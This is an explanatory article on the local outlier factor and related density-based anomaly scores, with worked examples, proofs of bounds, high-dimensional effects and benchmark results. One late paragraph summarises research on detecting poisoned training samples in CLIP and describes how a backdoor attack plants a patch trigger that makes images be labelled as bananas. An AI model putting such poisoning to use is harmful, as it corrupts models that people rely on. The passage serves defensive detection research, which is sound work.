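LRD is also a density only in a loose sense, because it divides by a distance, whereas the kNN density estimate divides by a volume. In the plane, tripling every distance around a point reduces its LRD to a third but its density to a ninth, so a LOF of 3 corresponds to roughly a ninefold difference in density.

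These formulas use only distances, not coordinates, so LOF works for any data with a suitable distance. Maus (2026), in *Comparison of Outlier Detection Algorithms on String Data*, applied it to text strings using the Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. The results depend on how well the distance matches what we mean by "similar". The dates "2000-01-01" and "1999-12-30" are 8 changes apart, but "2000-01-01" is only 7 changes from "200th time", which isn't a date. Maus therefore also tried a version of the distance that weights changes by the kinds of character involved.

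### A worked example with nine points

Suppose nine points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 20, 26, 32 and 38, and let k = 2. The first four form a tight cluster with gaps of 1, and the last four form a loose cluster with gaps of 6. The point at 7 is 4 away from the tight cluster and corresponds to A.

For point 7, the two nearest neighbours are 3 and 2, at distances 4 and 5, so its k-distance is 5. Point 3 has a k-distance of 2 and point 2 has a k-distance of 1. Both are smaller than the distances from point 7, so the reachability distances remain 4 and 5. Their average is 4.5, so the LRD of point 7 is 1/4.5, or 0.222.

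The neighbours of point 1 are points 0 and 2, both at distance 1. Point 0 is at the end of the cluster and has a k-distance of 2, so the reachability distance of point 1 with respect to point 0 is 2. Its reachability distance with respect to point 2 is 1. The average is 1.5, so the LRD is 0.667. Reachability distance is not symmetric, since the reachability distance of point 0 with respect to point 1 is 1.

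| Point | k-distance | Neighbours | Reachability distances | LRD | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3, 2 | 4, 5 | 0.222 | 3 |
| 20 | 12 | 26, 32 | 6, 12 | 0.111 | 1 |
| 26 | 6 | 20, 32 | 12, 6 | 0.111 | 1 |
| 32 | 6 | 26, 38 | 6, 12 | 0.111 | 1 |
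| 38 | 12 | 32, 26 | 6, 12 | 0.111 | 1 |

Both neighbours of point 7 have an LRD of 0.667, so its LOF is 0.667 / 0.222 = 3. Every other point has the same LRD as its neighbours, so its LOF is exactly 1.

The k-distance ranks the same points differently. Point 7 has a k-distance of 5, larger than that of any point in the tight cluster but smaller than that of every point in the loose one. The score that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed would therefore rank all four loose points as more outlying than point 7.

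LRD doesn't fix this. Point 7 has an LRD of 0.222, twice that of the loose points, so a detector that flags points with a low LRD still flags the whole loose cluster before point 7. Despite its name, local reachability density is an absolute density. It smooths the distances, but only the final ratio compares a point with its surroundings.

### What the floor contributes

We can see the effect of the floor by using ordinary distances instead, a variant Schubert calls Simplified-LOF. In the nine-point example, the points at the ends of the clusters (0, 3, 20 and 38) then have a LOF of 1.5, the points inside the clusters have 0.83, and point 7 has 3.75. The end points score higher because their neighbours all lie on one side, the same edge effect that lowers a kNN density estimate. With the floor, their LOF is 1.

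The floor removes the edge effect in the four-point clusters, but it doesn't always do so. In a row of ten evenly spaced points, again with k = 2, it only reduces the LOF of the end points from 1.5 to 1.25.

Schubert compared scores with and without the floor on artificial data spread almost evenly over a square, where every score should be close to 1. The highest score was 1.49 without the floor and 1.207 with it. Schubert explains that the floor helps because, when two points have the same neighbours and both lie within those neighbours' k-distances, it replaces all of their distances and gives them exactly the same LRD. A real outlier usually lies beyond its neighbours' k-distances, so its reachability distances hardly change. The floor therefore mainly affects scores inside clusters, where the differences are mostly noise.

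### Bounds on the local outlier factor

Breunig and colleagues proved that points deep inside a cluster have a LOF close to 1. In their Lemma 1, "deep" means that all of p's neighbours are in the cluster and so are all of its neighbours' neighbours. If a and b are the smallest and largest reachability distances in the cluster, then

a/b ≤ LOF(p) ≤ b/a.

So if the reachability distances vary between 1 and 1.2, LOF is between 0.83 and 1.2.

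Taken literally, the lemma's definition of b includes pairs of points at opposite ends of the cluster. In a row of 100 points spaced 1 apart, b would be 99 and the lemma would put LOF between 1/99 and 99, a range too wide to be useful. But the proof needs only the distances between neighbours. With k = 2, those distances are all 1 deep inside the row, so the LOF there is exactly 1.

Theorem 1 uses only the distances between neighbours and applies to any point, inside a cluster or not. Let direct_min and direct_max be the smallest and largest reachability distances of p with respect to its neighbours. Let indirect_min and indirect_max be the smallest and largest reachability distances of those neighbours with respect to their own neighbours. Then

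direct_min / indirect_max ≤ LOF(p) ≤ direct_max / indirect_min.

The proof is short. The average reachability distance of p must lie between direct_min and direct_max, because an average lies between its smallest and largest terms. LRD is one over this average, so

1/direct_max ≤ LRD(p) ≤ 1/direct_min.

In the same way, every neighbour o satisfies

1/indirect_max ≤ LRD(o) ≤ 1/indirect_min,

and so does the average of the neighbours' LRDs. LOF is that average divided by LRD(p). It is smallest when the average is 1/indirect_max and LRD(p) is 1/direct_min, which gives direct_min / indirect_max. It is largest when the average is 1/indirect_min and LRD(p) is 1/direct_max, which gives direct_max / indirect_min.

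For point 7, the direct distances are 4 and 5. Its neighbours, 3 and 2, have reachability distances of 1 and 2 with respect to their own neighbours. By the theorem, its LOF lies between 4/2 = 2 and 5/1 = 5, and it is in fact 3.

The bounds widen as the distances vary more. If the direct and indirect distances each vary by a fraction x on either side of their midpoints, and the direct midpoint is R times the indirect one, the bounds are R(1 − x)/(1 + x) and R(1 + x)/(1 − x). For R = 3, the bounds are 2.71 and 3.32 when x is 5%, 2.45 and 3.67 when x is 10%, and 1 and 9 when x is 50%.

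The distances usually vary little if all of p's neighbours belong to one cluster, even when p itself is outside it. This is true of A in the 502-point example. The far outlier has neighbours in both clusters, so its distances vary a lot and the bounds can be loose.

Theorem 2 tightens the bounds in such cases by dividing the neighbours into groups, typically one for each cluster. If group i makes up a share w_i of the neighbours, the lower bound is

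(sum of w_i × direct_min,i) × (sum of w_i / indirect_max,i),

where the minimum and maximum are now taken within each group. The upper bound swaps the minimums and maximums. (In one illustration, the paper prints a division between the two sums, but the theorem and its proof multiply them.)

Suppose half of a point's neighbours are in a tight cluster, with direct distances from 4 to 5 and indirect distances from 1 to 2. The other half are in a loose cluster, with direct distances from 9 to 10 and indirect distances from 6 to 7. Theorem 1 puts the LOF between 4/7 and 10/1, or 0.57 to 10, so the point could be anything from ordinary to extreme. Theorem 2 gives a lower bound of 6.5 × (0.25 + 0.071) = 2.1 and an upper bound of 7.5 × (0.5 + 0.083) = 4.4, so the point is clearly less dense than its surroundings. Even for point 7, putting each of its two neighbours in a separate group narrows the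 range from 2–5 to 2.25–4.5.

### Reading a score and setting a cut-off

Breunig and colleagues illustrate local outliers with 375 players in the German soccer league, described by games played, goals per game and position. Hans-Jörg Butt had the third-highest LOF, 1.67. He was the only goalkeeper who had scored, and his seven goals in 34 games would have been unremarkable for a forward.

It isn't obvious where to draw the line between outliers and normal points, because the highest LOF in the soccer data was only 1.87, while Osgood had an LOF of 6.0 when Breunig and colleagues repeated one of Knorr and Ng's ice-hockey tests. The reference page for *LocalOutlierFactor* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives a default cut-off of 1.5 and attributes it to the original paper, where Breunig and colleagues discuss individual soccer players with LOFs above 1.5.

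That cut-off would miss a clear outlier in *OPTICS-OF*, which uses a 43-point version of the same problem, with two clusters of 20 points and three outliers. The outlier beside the tight cluster had a factor of only 1.4, but it still stood out well because the 40 cluster points all had factors between 0.993 and 1.003. Its factor is low partly because the older definition counts each point among its own neighbours, which pulls the factor towards 1. If we do the same in the nine-point example, keeping the same two other neighbours for each point, the LOF of point 7 falls from 3 to 2.43.

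A user can instead give scikit-learn the expected fraction of outliers, and the program sets the cut-off to flag about that fraction of the training data. This avoids a fixed cut-off, but the user must guess how common outliers are.

When it scores new points, scikit-learn takes the neighbours, their k-distances and their LRDs only from the reference set, so similar outliers among the new points can't lower one another's LOFs. If the data set contains points at 7, 7.1 and 7.2 instead of just 7, then with k = 2 they are each other's neighbours and have LOFs between 0.88 and 1.33. If all three are new inputs scored against the other eight points, their LOFs are 3.0, 3.07 and 3.13.

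### Choosing the number of neighbours

The nine-point example is sensitive to k:

| k | LOF of point 7 | LOFs in the tight cluster | LOFs in the loose cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.92–1.10 | 1.03–1.40 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.94–1.10 | 1.85–1.98 |

At k = 4, point 7 looks normal and the loose points look like outliers, the reverse of what we want. Each point in the tight cluster has only three fellow members, so its fourth neighbour is point 7. These five points are all neighbours of one another and have similar LRDs, so point 7 does not stand out. Each loose point also has only three fellow members, so at least one of its neighbours is in the much denser group on the left, which makes the whole loose cluster look sparse by comparison.

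LOF doesn't consistently rise or fall as k grows. Breunig and colleagues drew points from a single normal distribution and calculated their LOFs for every k from 2 to 50. The highest LOF dropped at first as the smoothing took effect, then went up and down before it settled. They therefore recommend calculating LOF over a range of k.

Breunig and colleagues give two reasons for a lower limit on k. The first is that LOF values are noisy when k is small. On the normally distributed data, their spread stabilized only once k was at least 10. On evenly spread data, which has no outliers, some points had LOFs well above 1 when k was below 10. The second reason is that a cluster needs more than k points for anything to be an outlier relative to it, which is why the example failed at k = 4. They found that a lower limit of 10 to 20 worked well on most of their data.

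The upper limit for k should be the largest number of nearby points that could all be outliers together. In an example with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points, members of the largest cluster have a LOF of about 1 for every k from 10 to 50. Members of the 10-point cluster are strong outliers for k from 10 to 35, because their k nearest neighbours must include points outside the cluster.

From k = 36, the neighbourhoods of the 35-point cluster start to include points from the 10-point cluster, and the two behave much like a single group of 45. At k = 45, the neighbourhoods of this combined group start to include points from the 500-point cluster, and the members of the 35-point cluster become outliers too. Whether 35 similar points are a cluster or a batch of outliers depends on the application. A user who considers them a cluster should keep the upper limit on k below 35.

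Breunig and colleagues rank each point by its highest LOF over the range of k, because the lowest could hide an outlier completely and the average could weaken its score. In the nine-point example with k = 1 to 4, the highest LOF is 4 for point 7 and at most 1.98 for any other point, so point 7 ranks first. Its lowest LOF is 0.94, which would make it look ordinary. However, taking the highest LOF can also raise the scores of normal points. The loose points now score up to 1.98, though they score 1 at k = 2.

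Calculating LOF for a range of k values adds little computation when finding neighbours is the slow part, because the program finds the neighbours for the largest k once, stores their distances and calculates every LOF from those. In Breunig and colleagues' tests, a search index kept the time spent finding neighbours nearly linear in the number of points for two and five dimensions, but was much less effective for ten and twenty.

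Many users pick a single value of k. scikit-learn's *Outlier detection with Local Outlier Factor (LOF)* repeats the advice about cluster sizes, but adds that people generally don't know these sizes and that k = 20 seems to work well. For features of small image patches, *SoftPatch+* (2024) found that results were better with k above 5 and not very sensitive to k beyond that, though a very large k can link separate clusters.

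Other work finds the choice more important. *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning Method for Local Outlier Factor* (Xu, Kakde and Chaudhuri, 2019) says that LOF's performance depends greatly on its settings and proposes a rule of thumb for tuning them. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) describes a method that chooses settings for a new, unlabelled data set based on how well different settings did on existing benchmarks. This improved performance by 58% on average over LOF's default settings. A default of 20 may therefore be a reasonable place to start, but other settings can be much more accurate.

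Programs also differ in whether they count a point as one of its own neighbours. The R package dbscan does (Hahsler, *Local Outlier Factor Score*), so a setting of 21 there corresponds to k = 20 in scikit-learn. The data-analysis library *ELKI* (2019) stopped doing so from version 0.7.0. Breunig and colleagues exclude the point in their definitions, but they also remark that a setting of 2 reduces reachability distances to ordinary distances, which is true only if the point counts as one of the two. The difference hardly matters at k = 20 but can change the result when k is very small.

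### Very tight clusters and duplicate points

Because LOF is a ratio, it doesn't depend on the scale of the data. If we divide the first five points of the example by 1,000, they become 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.007, and the LOF of the last point is still 3. This is misleading if the measurement error is larger than 0.004, but useful if a deviation that small is meaningful.

If a point p has at least k exact duplicates, all of its reachability distances are zero and its LRD is infinite. Its LOF is then undefined, because it divides infinity by infinity. A nearby point whose neighbours are such duplicates has a finite LRD, so its LOF is infinite however close it is to them.

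Breunig and colleagues mostly assume that there are no duplicates. For data that has them, they suggest extending each neighbourhood until it includes k different locations. Maus removes duplicates before running the algorithm, which avoids the division by zero but discards evidence of density. If 1,000 payments are for exactly the same amount, that amount is clearly normal, but after the removal it is a single point that may look isolated. Hahsler's manual page describes setting the LOF of heavily duplicated points to 1, on the grounds that so many points in one place can't be outliers. This is sensible for the duplicates but doesn't deal with the points around them.

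According to a correction proposed on GitHub, scikit-learn gives duplicates an LRD of 10^10 instead of infinity. A normal value 0.001 away from them has an LRD of about 1,000, so its LOF is about ten million. The proposed correction checks for scores this large and, if it finds any, raises k to one more than the number of copies of the most common value.

That could make k very large. In *Fast Outlier Detection Despite the Duplicates* (2013), Lee, Kang and colleagues examined a data set of US patents in which the most common point occurred 60,598 times. The five most common points made up 12.9% of the data but took 79.5% of the computation, because the computation needed to find neighbours grows with the square of the number of copies. Lee and colleagues merge identical points into one and store the count, which removes the repeated work and keeps the density information.

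## What high dimensions do to local density, and the proposed corrections

LRD divides by a distance instead of a volume, so it varies much less than the density does, and the difference grows with the number of dimensions. Rearranging the kNN density estimate gives

r_k = (k / (n c_d f))^(1/d),

where f is the estimated density. So the k-distance is proportional to f^(−1/d). The reachability distances around a point grow and shrink roughly in step with its k-distance, so LRD behaves like f^(1/d), the density to the power 1/d.

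| Dimensions | LRD ratio for a 16-fold density gap | Density ratio behind a 10% difference in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 6.7 |
| 512 | 1.005 | about 10^21 |

The last row has 512 dimensions, the same as a ResNet-18 feature vector. If one point's neighbours are 10% further away than another's, the two points' densities differ by a factor of 1.1^512, or about 10^21, but their LRDs differ by a factor of only 1.1. A LOF cut-off of 1.5 corresponds to a density ratio of about 10^90, so a cut-off that works in two dimensions is useless in 512.

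This compression shrinks the noise too, so it doesn't necessarily make outliers harder to rank. With k = 10, a kNN density estimate varies by about a third through chance alone. In 512 dimensions, that changes the k-distance by only about 0.06%, so a 10% difference would be far too large to be chance. The more serious problems are that distances can become nearly equal, a few points can appear in a large share of the neighbour lists, and the number of dimensions that matter can differ between parts of the data.

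### Distance concentration

Suppose every coordinate of every point comes independently from a standard normal distribution. In two dimensions, the distance between two random points averages about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 512 dimensions, it averages about 32, with a standard deviation of 1, so almost all pairs of points are about the same distance apart. This effect is called distance concentration.

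In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a general version. Let D be the distance from a query point to a random data point. If the variance of the ratio of D to its average goes to zero as dimensions are added, then for a fixed number of data points, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest one approaches 1. This is because each distance divided by the average approaches 1, so the largest and smallest of them do too. In simulations, the effect appeared with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

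*High-Dimensional Outlier Detection*, a textbook chapter, concludes that in high dimensions all points lie in almost equally sparse regions, which leaves little to distinguish an outlier. But this depends on how the outlier differs from the other points. In the bell-curve example, the squared distance between two ordinary points averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). Shifting an outlier by 1 in every coordinate raises its average squared distance to ordinary points by d. That increase is half a standard deviation in two dimensions and eight standard deviations in 512, so the extra dimensions make this outlier easier to find. Shifting an outlier by 5 in a single coordinate adds only 25, however many dimensions there are. That is about six standard deviations in two dimensions but only 0.4 in 512, where random variation in the other 511 coordinates hides it.

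The problem is also less severe in clustered data. Beyer and colleagues point out that a query inside a tight cluster is still clearly closer to that cluster than to other points, even if those points all look equally far away.

### Hubs

If every point lists its k nearest neighbours, each point appears in k lists on average. In high dimensions, some points, called hubs, appear in far more lists, while others, called antihubs, appear in few or none. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution and counted how often each one appeared in the others' lists of five neighbours. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows as the upper tail lengthens. For these counts, it was 0.1 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

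Hubs arise because some points are closer to the centre of the data than others. In 100 dimensions, a typical point in the bell-curve example is about 10 from the centre, and its distance to a random other point averages about 14.1. For a point two standard deviations closer to the centre, that average is about 13.1. This difference greatly raises the point's odds of being a nearest neighbour, because the distances have a standard deviation of less than 1 and nearest neighbours come from the extreme low end of the distances. Radovanović and colleagues proved that the gap between the two averages keeps growing with the number of dimensions once that number is large enough. In clustered data, hubs tend to be near the cluster centres.

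Antihubs are far from most other points and tend to have large k-distances. Some detectors therefore use the number of times a point appears in other points' neighbour lists as its outlier score. *CFOF* (2019) describes how antihubs become so common in very high dimensions that most of the data set consists of outliers with identical scores. LOF doesn't count appearances, but hubs can still affect it. If the same central points fill most of the neighbour lists, LOF compares an ordinary point with the centre of its cluster instead of with its own surroundings, and any error in a hub's LRD affects many other scores.

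*GICDM* (2026) aims to reduce the effect of hubs on the evaluation of image generators. It measures hubness by how often the top 1% of points appear in other points' nearest-neighbour lists, compared with the average, and by the share of points that never appear in any. Both measures rise with dimension for Gaussian data.

### Intrinsic dimension

These problems can be much less severe than the number of coordinates would lead one to expect. Beyer and colleagues give the example of data in which each point's coordinates are all equal. The points then lie on a diagonal line, so finding neighbours is a one-dimensional problem and the distances don't concentrate, however many coordinates there are.

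The intrinsic dimension of a data set is roughly the number of independent directions in which the points vary. Each point on a crumpled sheet of paper has three coordinates, but the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two. Radovanović and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of 50 real data sets. One had 15,154 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of about 10. Across all 50, the skewness of the neighbour counts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension.

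They also shuffled the values within each coordinate separately. This keeps each coordinate's distribution but breaks the relationships between coordinates, so the intrinsic dimension rises to the number of coordinates. For one data set with 216 coordinates and an intrinsic dimension of about 8, the skewness rose from 0.8 to 5.5. It also rose considerably for most of the other high-dimensional data sets. Since the number of coordinates stayed the same, the increase must come from the intrinsic dimension.

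*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that the smallest distances from a point depend on the intrinsic dimension. If a network's 512 features vary in only 20 directions around some input, a 10% difference in distance means a density ratio of about 6.7, not the 10^21 that 512 dimensions would imply. A kNN density estimate that uses the volume of a 512-dimensional ball therefore greatly overstates density differences, though it still ranks points by their k-distances.

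### Local intrinsic dimensionality and its estimate

Different parts of a data set can have different intrinsic dimensions. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures the dimension around a single point by how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2 on a line, 4 in the plane and 8 in three dimensions. So if a ball around a point holds 10 data points and a ball of twice the radius holds 80, the dimension there is about ln 8 / ln 2 = 3.

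For the exact definition, let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within a distance r of x. Then

LID(x) = the limit of r F′(r) / F(r) as r goes to zero,

where F′ is the derivative of F. If F(r) is proportional to r^m, then r F′(r) / F(r) is m at every r. LID need not be a whole number.

In practice, we have to estimate LID from a finite set of neighbours. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, who used LID to detect adversarial images, give the standard maximum-likelihood estimate. If s_1, s_2 and so on up to s_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, then

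estimated LID = 1 / (average of ln(s_k / s_i) over i = 1 to k).

If the neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are 1.386, 0.693 and 0. Their average is 0.693, so the estimated LID is 1.44. If the distances are 3, 3.5 and 4, the logarithms are 0.288, 0.134 and 0, their average is 0.140, and the estimated LID is 7.12. In the second case, most neighbours are near the edge of the ball, which is typical in high dimensions because most of the ball's volume is there. Both points have a k-distance of 4 and therefore the same kNN density estimate, so LID adds information to that estimate.

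Three neighbours are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a reliable estimate. Even if F(r) is exactly proportional to r^m, this estimate averages k/(k − 2) times the true value, which is three times too high for k = 3 and 11% too high for k = 20. With 20 neighbours, its standard deviation is still about 24% of its average. More neighbours reduce the noise but make the estimate less local. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) notes that neighbour-based estimators perform worse in high dimensions. The theory assumes a very small neighbourhood, but in high dimensions even the nearest neighbours may be far away.

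*SupLID* (2025) uses LID to help find unfamiliar objects in images. The paper notes that LID adapts to changes in dimension across the data and needs only the distances many other detectors already use.

### Variants of the local outlier factor

Most variants of LOF change some other step and leave the dimension out. Simplified LOF changes the density step. The version in most recent work replaces the LRD of each point with one divided by its k-distance, which avoids calculating reachability distances. (The version without the floor that we applied to the nine-point example instead used the average distance to the neighbours.) The score is then

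Simplified LOF(q) = average of r_k(q) / r_k(o) over the k nearest neighbours o.

In the nine-point example, this gives point 7 a value of 3.75, the points at the ends of the clusters 2, and those inside the clusters 0.75.

Local outlier probabilities (LoOP) replaces LOF's average reachability distance with the root-mean-square distance to the neighbours, and converts the resulting ratio into a score between 0 and 1. According to *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025), this makes the result less sensitive to k. The score is easier to interpret than a LOF value, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of such points are outliers. Schubert, who helped develop LoOP, wrote of never having been "entirely content" with it, although it performed well in experiments.

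Some other variants choose the neighbours differently, for example by also using the points that have q in their own neighbour lists. Others replace LRD with a kernel density estimate.

### A score that accounts for dimension

*Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score called DAO that uses the LID of each neighbour. DAO estimates the expected ratio of the density at a random nearby point to the density at q, in the limit as the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing. A ratio of 1 means that q fits its surroundings, and a larger ratio means that q lies in a sparser region than its neighbours.

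We can derive the formula by comparing q with one neighbour, o. A ball of radius r_k(q) around q holds about k/n of the data, and so does a ball of radius r_k(o) around o. To compare densities, we need balls of the same size, so we change the radius of the ball around o to r_k(q). By the definition of LID, this multiplies its share of the data by about (r_k(q) / r_k(o))^LID(o). The two balls now have equal volumes, so this is also the ratio of their densities. Averaging over the neighbours gives

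DAO(q) = average of (r_k(q) / r_k(o))^LID(o) over the k nearest neighbours o.

If every LID is 1, this is exactly Simplified LOF. Reading Simplified LOF as a density ratio therefore means assuming that the data are one-dimensional around every point. The same is true of LOF, apart from its smoothing, because LRD also depends on distance to the first power.

Suppose one point lies near a cluster with a LID of 1 and has a k-distance twice that of its neighbours. Another lies near a cluster with a LID of 8 and has a k-distance 1.5 times that of its neighbours. Simplified LOF gives them scores of 2 and 1.5, so the first ranks higher. DAO gives them 2 and 1.5^8 = 25.6, which reverses the order. DAO's order is more sensible because, with k = 10, chance alone makes k-distances vary by about a third in one dimension but only about 4% in eight, so the second point is much harder to explain as noise.

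However, the score is sensitive to errors in the LID estimate because LID is the exponent. If the estimate for the second cluster is 6 instead of 8, the score falls from 25.6 to 11.4.

Anderberg and colleagues first tested DAO on 480 synthetic data sets, each with two clusters of 800 points with 32 coordinates. One cluster always had an intrinsic dimension of 8, and the other had between 2 and 32. After allowing for each cluster's shape, they labelled the points furthest from its centre, about 5% of the total, as outliers. All the methods did equally well when both clusters had a dimension of 8. As the difference in dimension grew, DAO kept its accuracy while LOF, Simplified LOF and especially the k-distance lost some of theirs. The AUROC of the k-distance fell behind DAO's by almost one percentage point for each dimension of difference. The labels suit DAO, though, because points at the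 edge of a cluster count as equally abnormal whatever the cluster's dimension.

DAO's performance also depended on the LID estimator. The maximum-likelihood estimate worked well, but with neural-network estimates, DAO did worse than LOF on some of the data. Anderberg and colleagues suspect that the network learned mostly from the normal points and so represented the surroundings of outliers poorly.

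They then used 393 real data sets with between 2 and 649 features. DAO had the best average rank by AUROC, well ahead of LOF, Simplified LOF and the k-distance. Its advantage tended to be larger where LID varied more across the data, as the theory predicts, but the correlations were weak (0.34 for the advantage over Simplified LOF, 0.23 over LOF and 0.14 over the k-distance).

These results are good evidence that dimension matters, but they probably overstate the benefit in practice. For every method, Anderberg and colleagues reported the highest AUROC from any k between 5 and 100, but a user without labelled outliers can't tell which k is best. DAO also has a second setting, the number of neighbours used to estimate LID, for which they tried 12 values. And 350 of the 393 data sets came from one repository, so the results may not be fully independent.

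A later test on neural network features found no clear benefit from DAO. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, looked for poisoned training data in CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. In a typical attack, someone adds a small patch to a few training images and gives them captions about bananas, so that the trained model labels any image with the patch as a banana. The researchers tested ten attacks on each of two image networks. On ResNet-50, the AUROCs of DAO and Simplified LOF never differed by more than 0.04 percentage points. On ViT-B/16, DAO did worse than Simplified LOF on eight of the ten attacks, and the plain k-distance beat both on five. In DAO's worst case relative to the k-distance, DAO scored 84.5% and the k-distance scored 99.7%.

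Huang and colleagues also tried LID alone as a score. Its AUROC ranged from 12.9%, far worse than guessing, to 99.3%, so a high LID isn't a reliable sign of this kind of abnormality.

### Corrections for uneven density in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on detecting faulty machines from their sounds has returned to a simpler correction, rescaling distances by local density. A detector may have many recordings of a machine under its usual conditions but only a few under new ones, so normal sounds under the new conditions lie further from their neighbours. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025) adjusts the distance to each reference point according to the density around that point. This raises scores measured against points in dense regions and lowers those measured against points in sparse regions, and it can change which reference point counts as the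 nearest.

Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, worked out what such a correction removes. If m is the local intrinsic dimension at x, then, apart from noise,

r_k ≈ (k / (n p(x) c_m))^(1/m).

So when m varies between regions, adding data makes the higher-dimensional regions look sparser by comparison. Increasing n from 1,000 to a million shrinks the k-distance by a factor of about 4 where m = 5, but only 1.4 where m = 20. This helps explain why the k-distance did so badly on the synthetic clusters of different dimension.

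Wilkinghoff and Tan analyse a version that divides a point's k-distance by its average distance to its K nearest neighbours. The factor that depends on n and p(x) is the same in both distances and cancels, but a normal point's score still depends on the dimension m. With k = K = 3, the typical distances to the three nearest neighbours are proportional to 1, 2 and 3 when m = 1, so the score is 3/2 = 1.5. When m = 10, they are proportional to 1, 1.07 and 1.12, and the score is 1.05. The correction still improved detection in tests on four years of public benchmarks, using features from four audio networks.

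It also shares LOF's difficulty with small clusters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that a fixed number of neighbours can include points from outside the cluster, so that the average distance no longer describes the point's surroundings. This happens sooner for recordings made under the new conditions. The paper proposes looking for a sudden jump in the sorted neighbour distances, which suggests that the next neighbour belongs to another cluster.

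### Scaling coordinates and feature bagging

Neither LID nor a density correction helps much if the original distances give weight to the wrong coordinates. Suppose a bank compares payments by amount, with a standard deviation of 500 euros, and by the customer's age, with a standard deviation of 15 years. An ordinary difference of 500 euros adds far more to the distance than an extreme difference of 45 years. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns these differences into 1 and 3. *DR-SNE* (2026), for example, scales all features this way before compressing data to two dimensions and testing outlier scores on the result.

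Scaling doesn't change the LID, because a stretched plane is still two-dimensional. It also doesn't remove irrelevant coordinates, and it can magnify one that contains only a little noise. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) addresses this by using local estimates of dimension to help choose which features to keep.

Feature bagging, which Lazarevic and Kumar (2005) introduced in *Feature bagging for outlier detection*, runs a detector such as LOF on many random subsets of the coordinates instead of searching for the best subset. Each run scores every point, and the final score combines the results, for example by averaging them. An outlier that irrelevant coordinates hide in the full data may stand out in some of the subsets. Lazarevic and Kumar reported "non-trivial improvements" over a single run of the detector on several synthetic and real data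 sets.

In the earlier example, an outlier shifted by 5 in one of 512 coordinates had a squared distance that differed from that of ordinary points by only 0.4 standard deviations. In a subset of eight coordinates that includes the shifted one, the difference is about three standard deviations. But only one subset in 64 includes that coordinate, so averaging over all subsets would mostly dilute the signal. Feature bagging should work better when many coordinates each reveal the outlier.

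Averaging can also undo the benefit of using feature subsets. The squared distance between two fixed points, averaged over all subsets of a given size, is a fixed fraction of their squared distance over all features. Any improvement must therefore come from the later steps, where each subset can give a point different neighbours and a different LOF.

The scores must also be comparable. ELKI's *Class FeatureBagging* allows only repeated runs of the same algorithm, because different algorithms produce scores with different ranges. LOF scores alone also differ in range if the feature subsets vary in size. A 16-fold density gap gives a LOF of about 4 with two independent coordinates but 1.32 with ten, so a simple average gives the smaller subsets more influence.

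## How global and local scores compare on labelled outliers

Whether LOF or the k-distance works better depends on which points are the true outliers. If point 7 is the only outlier in the nine-point example, with k = 2, LOF ranks it first, so its AUROC is 100%. The k-distance ranks point 7 above the four tight points but below the four loose ones, so its AUROC is 50%. If the four loose points are the outliers instead, perhaps because they came from a faulty sensor, the k-distance ranks them above the other five points, and its AUROC is 100%. LOF scores them the same as the tight points and lower than point 7, so its AUROC is 40%, counting ties as half.

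### Global, local and clustered anomalies

A global anomaly lies in a region that is sparse compared with the whole dataset. A local anomaly, like point 7, lies in a region that is sparse only compared with its neighbours' regions. Clustered anomalies lie close together, so each one makes the others look less isolated, which is called masking. These properties can overlap. The four loose points, treated as outliers, are both global and clustered.

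Gu and colleagues constructed small examples to show where methods fail. They included the isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and scores a point by how few splits separate it from the rest. When the anomalies were local, LOF detected them, but neighbour distances and the isolation forest did not. When the anomalies formed a small cluster some way from the normal data, LOF classified some of them as normal, while the other methods detected them. When the anomalies lay in the middle of a ring of normal points, LOF and neighbour distances both worked, but the isolation forest performed poorly, presumably because a point in the middle of a ring has ordinary values of each coordinate.

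### Results on real tables

Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, compared 32 methods on 52 numerical tabular datasets. Each method scored the whole dataset, including the anomalies. Methods can't be tuned without labels, so the researchers averaged each method's AUROC over a range of sensible settings (k from 5 to 30 for neighbour methods). They then ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether the differences in rank were larger than expected by chance.

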